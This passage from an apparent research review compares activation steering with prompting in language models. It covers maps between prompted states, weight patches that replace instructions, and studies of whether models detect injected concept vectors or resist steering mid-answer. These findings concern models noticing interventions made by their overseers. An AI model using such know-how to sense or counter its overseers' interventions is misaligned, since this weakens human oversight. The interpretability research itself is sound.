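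Steering vectors can closely match the prompted activations in every layer without matching what the prompt contributes in each one. The all-layer constant vectors and the all-layer PSR vectors both came close to the prompted activations, yet they pointed in quite different directions at the same layers. When vectors are trained jointly, one layer's vector can compensate for another's. If a prompt adds 2 units in one layer and 3 in the next, an imitation can add 1 and then 4, and the totals match from the second layer on. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore recommend replacing the prompt's contribution in one layer at a time, while the prompt continues to act in the others.

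### How much of a prompt is a constant shift

PSR models can move tokens along only one direction. Cheng and Kriegeskorte asked how much flexibility a map needs to turn a model's states under one prompt into its states under another. They studied OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with three sets of texts, and BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with three sets of images. For each of the 1,920 short stories in one text set, they recorded the last input token's state after "What topic is this text about?" and after "What emotion does this text express?"

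They fitted five kinds of map, each meant to include the one before it, and tested each on stories or images left out of the fit:

| Map | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | h + b | Moves every state by the same vector |
| Rigid with uniform scaling | b + c(h − a)Q | Rotates or reflects the whole set and changes its size |
| Rigid with axis scaling | b + (h − a)QD | Stretches each aligned axis separately |
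| Affine | b + (h − a)M | Mixes and stretches dimensions freely |
| Nonlinear | b + g(h − a) | Bends the set, using a small neural network g |

Translation, which is ordinary steering with a constant vector, explained the largest share of the change. Affine maps added the next largest share, followed by rigid maps with uniform scaling. Axis scaling and nonlinearity added the least, in roughly equal amounts. This ranking held for all six groups of prompt pairs. Translation dominated in early layers, while the other maps contributed mostly in middle and late layers.

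However, adding a constant vector cannot change the distances between inputs at the layer where it is added. For example, two joyful stories on different topics might have states 6 units apart, while a joyful and a sad story on the same topic are 2 units apart. A prompt about emotion might reverse these distances, grouping the stories by emotion. Translation leaves both distances unchanged, and rotation with uniform scaling leaves their ratio unchanged. This mathematical limit partly explains why only the two most flexible maps, affine and nonlinear, came close to the required arrangement, with the nonlinear map closest. For the same reason, no choice of vector can make the steered states fully match the prompted ones at the injection layer, so later layers would have to produce the grouping.

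Cheng and Kriegeskorte also inserted the mapped states into runs with the first prompt. Translation alone changed behaviour substantially, and more flexible maps brought it closer to behaviour under the second prompt. In their LLaVA-OneVision examples, when the original question was "Are there people in this image?", a translation at layer 22 made the model give a number for images with people, usually the right one, but the model still answered "no" for images without people. When the original question was "What is the capital of France?", the translation made it answer "two" for nearly every image. A rotation with uniform scaling gave the same count as the state copied from a real counting prompt in five of the seven examples.

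The constant shift thus seems to select the counting task, but it works well only if the state already contains the information needed for counting. The model collects that information when the question is about people, but not when it is about France.

The small share for nonlinear maps is less conclusive. The network g had a hidden layer of 512 units, far fewer than the dimensions of these models' residual streams, so it could not represent even every affine map. Cheng and Kriegeskorte therefore treat its contribution as a lower bound.

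The fitted maps also generalized only partly. In Llama, maps fitted to a paraphrase of the second prompt worked about as well as the originals except in the earliest layers. But when the researchers applied maps fitted on the emotional stories to passages in different writing styles, translation explained much less in the deeper layers. Part of a difference-in-means vector probably reflects the texts it was computed from rather than the instruction.

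### Imitating what attention delivers

One can also imitate an instruction at the point where attention delivers it to later tokens. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, measure the change that an instruction makes to the attention output for a token x:

δ_x = A(with the instruction) − A(without it)

The MLP then receives a + δ_x instead of a, the attention output without the instruction. If W is the MLP's first weight matrix, changing it by

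D_x = W δ_x aᵀ / ‖a‖²

makes up for the missing instruction exactly, because aᵀa = ‖a‖² and therefore

(W + D_x)a = Wa + Wδ_x = W(a + δ_x)

The instruction's effect also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, and adding δ_x to the layer's final bias supplies that part. For one token in one layer, the change to the weights replaces the instruction exactly. Zhu and Zhu's theorem achieves an exact match by altering a token that an attention head reads, while this construction supplies the change in the head's output directly, without requiring the head to read anything.

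Each token requires its own D_x and δ_x. To get a reusable patch, Mazzawi and colleagues average δ_x over examples and fit one matrix to all the weight changes by least squares. The average is a difference-in-means vector computed on attention outputs. This gives a justification for that common method, since the average is the constant vector with the smallest squared error. The matrix makes the steering effect depend on the token, much as an affine map does.

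They applied such patches to every layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B and then removed the instruction:

| Task | With the instruction | Patched, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

For arithmetic and translation, a fixed patch evidently supplies most of what the later computation needs from the instruction. The poor result for capitals is harder to interpret, because task vectors and function vectors transferred this task well in larger models. The small model or the averaging may be responsible. On the invented pairs, accuracy fell significantly when the test questions used a different template from the one used to compute the patch. A patch can therefore match the instruction's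 results and still depend on one particular wording.

In another test, rewriting comments with the patch reduced their toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, about the same as the 6.7% achieved with the instruction. But the text again differed, as the patched model's rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference versions, scoring 62.2 against 68.1 with the instruction.

Izawa and colleagues' persona experiments suggest that the source of the signal within attention also matters. For humour in Qwen2.5-7B, steering the whole attention output gave an average trait score of 28.9 at acceptable coherence, less than half the score from steering the style modulation heads. So intervening on attention is not enough to avoid damaging the text. They also found that general-knowledge scores stayed within 0.5% of normal for five of the six personas, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. Testing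 a patched model's accuracy on short answers could miss the same kind of damage.

### Testing whether the imitation uses the same route

Intervening in every layer imitates a prompt most closely, but it is a poor test of whether steering and prompting work through the same computation. It supplies the prompt's effect at each layer, so the model doesn't have to turn an early signal into the later states. Intervening in a single layer is more informative because the model computes everything after it. For instance, refusal steering at one layer worked almost as well with frozen attention scores, which suggests that later layers can use an injected signal without changing where they attend.

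Format instructions are a useful comparison because the two training objectives separate behaviour from fidelity on them. A test could take an instruction that both single-layer PSR models follow at least some of the time, and disable the late components that the prompted run needs to produce the format. If compliance collapsed in both steered runs, even the low-fidelity vector would depend on those components. If compliance survived only in the likelihood-trained run, training on outputs would have produced a different mechanism. Without such a test, the activation that an imitation fails to match could reflect either a different mechanism or a part of the prompt's effect that was unnecessary for the answer.

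## Whether models can tell steering from prompting

If prompting and steering merged completely at some layer, later layers would receive the same information in both runs, and the model's output could not depend on which method the experimenter used. But some models can report that someone has injected a concept into their activations. If a model reports this for a "bread" vector but not for the word "bread" in its prompt, the two runs still differ in the layers that produce the report. The behaviour that both methods cause could still run on a shared circuit, because the difference that affects the report may not affect that behaviour.

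### Asking a model about injected concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the standard experiment for testing whether models notice steering. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher would inject a "thought" into their activations on half of the trials, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To inject "bread", for example, Lindsey took the model's activation after "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average activation for other words, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the reply.

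Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, because a model that had already written an injected word such as "bread" could infer the injection from its own text. The production models never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one.

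Injecting a vector might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in affirmative answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a different result in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Injection raised the score of "Yes" over "No" as much for factual questions as for the question about injected thoughts, at all 40 combinations of layer and strength tested. A "yes" from a small model is therefore poor evidence that it detected the injection.

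### The same concept in the text

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, listed ten labelled tokens in a prompt and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none", rather than answer yes or no. When a concept was injected, Qwen3-4B chose the right token 54% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Without an injection, the three models correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time, respectively. These rates are probably higher than they would be for typical concepts, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in calibration.

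In another condition, the list contained the concept words themselves and nothing was injected. The models then rarely picked out the right position. Injecting a concept as a vector therefore leads to a report that including it as a word mostly does not, so some difference between the two must reach the layers that choose the answer. But an injected concept is out of place in a way that a word in a list is not, so the models could be responding to how unusual their state is rather than to how it came about.

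Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell steering from prompting by using a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt alone pushes the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish injection from prompting. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies in general. If so, an unusual prompt and an injected vector can trigger the same report, and prompting and steering may converge in the detection mechanism.

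*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found a similar lack of specificity in large open-weight models, which could report an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

One of Lindsey's other experiments gives more direct evidence of convergence. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the text before that reply, Opus 4 and 4.1 more often claimed that they had intended the word. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect. The vector apparently affected later computation in the same way as a plan that the model had formed while reading.

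### From an injected concept to "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects concepts injected at layer 37 of 62. The model reported 38% of injections on average across 500 concepts, with no false positives. The rate varied widely by concept, from 63 concepts the model never detected to 55 it detected at least 90% of the time.

To follow the signal, they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but compute an MLP's output from its input. They found two kinds of feature, gates and evidence carriers. Gates, mostly in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No". They are most active without an injection and become less active as the injection grows stronger. Evidence carriers, which number in the hundreds of thousands and are concentrated around layer 38, become more active with a stronger injection and suppress the gates. Some evidence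 carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms for "granite", and others to general features of text, such as interjections.

When Macar and colleagues kept the steering vector in place but reset up to 200 gates to their unsteered activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' steered activity into runs without a vector raised detection to at most 25.1%. The gates therefore account for much of the detection, but not all of it.

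The researchers also built an attribution graph for "bread". If A is a feature's activation, s the injection strength and L a measure of the model's answer, the feature's importance is

importance = (1/ΔL) ∫ (∂L/∂A)(∂A/∂s) ds

where ΔL is the total change in L, and the integral runs from no injection to full strength. A feature scores highly only if the injection changes it and it in turn changes the answer. The graph starts at layer 37 with food-related and more general features, passes through evidence carriers, and converges on the strongest gate, in layer 45.

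A second graph, made with an added vector trained to improve detection, shows a path all the way to an affirmative answer. The path runs from a layer-37 feature for meal descriptions, through features for clauses about conditions and for the boundary between a question and its answer, to a layer-60 feature that is active before words like "yes". The strongest gate matters less in this graph, so the path may not be the main one in the model without that vector.

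No single attention head was critical in this study, and disabling whole attention layers one at a time had little effect. Zou and colleagues selected heads jointly and did find important ones. Returning 32 middle-layer heads to their uninjected outputs suppressed reports of a position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which position the model named. Removing heads one at a time could miss such a group if the remaining heads compensate for the one removed. The task also differs because Zou and colleagues altered an earlier token, so the injection could reach the answer position only through attention, as in Zhu and Zhu's construction. The late heads attended mainly to the token just after the altered one.

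### Training models to detect steering

Detection is much more reliable after training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models with vectors for 500 concepts, added about two thirds of the way through the model at the last prompt token. Half of the detection examples contained an injected concept that the model had to name. A quarter contained an injection together with a prompt suggesting a different concept, an eighth contained random noise as long as a concept vector, and an eighth contained no injection. They then tested 121 new concepts:

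| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none.

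To study the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B, Fonseca Rivera and Africa subtracted the unsteered state from the steered one at each layer. They averaged this difference over the training concepts at layer 41, the last layer, and called the result the detection direction. For 18 new concepts, the difference's cosine similarity to that direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28, where the steering vector is added, to about 0.75 at layer 41. They describe this as different vectors gradually rotating into one shared direction.

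Some of this convergence is normal near the output, because all the steered runs are about to give the same kind of answer. For "anger", the change at layer 41 strongly favoured "Yes" and "detect" over "No". The gradual rise in earlier layers is more informative because it suggests that no single layer performs the conversion.

Disabling the five most important heads in any one layer changed detection by less than 3%. But holding all attention outputs in layers 29 to 41 at their unsteered values cut the detection probability for "anger" from 0.72 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 measured without steering. Detection therefore seems to depend on many heads, and a prompted run could easily use some of the same ones.

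### Whether size gives the vector away

Shih and colleagues found that steering vectors at early layers can be much longer than the change a prompt makes to the model's hidden state. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could detect interventions reliably without any self-monitoring, by reporting tampering whenever the size of that state passes a threshold.

Tests with random vectors count against the simplest version of this idea. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 could report concept vectors at strength 2, but it reported random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then only 9 of 100. In Zou and colleagues' task, random vectors of matched length left accuracy below chance. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's tests, the trained Gemma 2 9B correctly rejected 94% of noise vectors, but this is weaker evidence because the model had been trained on such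 vectors as negative examples.

Detection still depends on the size of the injected vector. The same trained model detected almost no injections at strengths below 1 and more than 90% of them at strength 2. Macar and colleagues found that longer concept vectors were, if anything, slightly less detectable (a correlation of −0.15), but they had multiplied all the vectors by four, so their comparison can't show whether a vector of natural length would go unreported.

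Noise is also an imperfect control for a concept vector, because later layers may hardly respond to a random direction. A stricter control would scale the concept vector down to the size of the activation change caused by reading the word. If the reports then stopped, the earlier ones would reflect an unusually large change along a meaningful direction, not a general difference between injecting a concept and reading it.

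### Corrections in the middle of an answer

Models sometimes correct themselves while a steering vector is still acting on them. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering every generated token towards an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation. It restarted its explanation in 7.4% of steered responses and improved it in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart.

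The off-topic text alone can trigger self-correction, so the correction does not necessarily show that the model detects the vector. Given the beginnings of these off-topic answers, the unsteered model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The vector seems mainly to hinder correction.

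The answers after the restart are harder to explain. With the vector still active, they scored 8.7 for relevance without any helpful text before them, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length, and 54.5 when the model continued from its own correction. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may help more than a generic passage does, or that the model activates other mechanisms when it corrects itself. Selection may also contribute, since they studied only episodes in which the correction had worked.

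They also found 26 SAE features whose activity differed depending on whether an unsteered answer was paired with the right question or the wrong one. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features did not reduce successful corrections. Features that distinguish on-topic from off-topic text in ordinary runs thus contribute to corrections in steered runs. The effect is modest, but it suggests that ordinary and steered runs share mechanisms.

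### Reporting a vector and acting on it

A trace of the injection can remain even when prompting and steering produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose two numbers in the final state matter. The first controls which capital the model names, and the second is left over from the injection. The prompted state is (5, 0) and the steered state is (5, 3). If the capital lookup uses only the first number and the gates respond only to the second, both runs name the capital through the same circuit, but only the steered run leads to a report of the injection. Such traces should be common, because additions to the residual stream persist by default.

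Real models show a similar separation. Macar and colleagues started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, so it only had to name the concept. Returning the gates to their unsteered activity reduced correct naming from 57.7% to 46.2%, a much smaller loss than the three-quarters drop in detection. Most of the vector's influence on what the model writes therefore does not depend on the gates. The base version of Gemma 3 27B could not tell injections from ordinary runs. It claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. Yet Nadaf's experiments showed that steering vectors work in base models.

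Detection also doesn't stop a vector from working. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models towards wrong answers to factual questions. Gemma 2 9B gave the intended wrong answer 14.1% of the time before detection training and 39.6% afterwards. But the training damaged other abilities, and untrained models often became incoherent under strong steering instead of giving the intended answer, so the increase doesn't mean that detection makes steering stronger.

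A model's denial that it was steered is also weak evidence that steering and prompting have converged. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B, detection of injections at half the usual strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose only from 0% to 7.3%. In many of the runs where the ordinary model answered "No", its activations evidently still contained enough information to reveal the injection.
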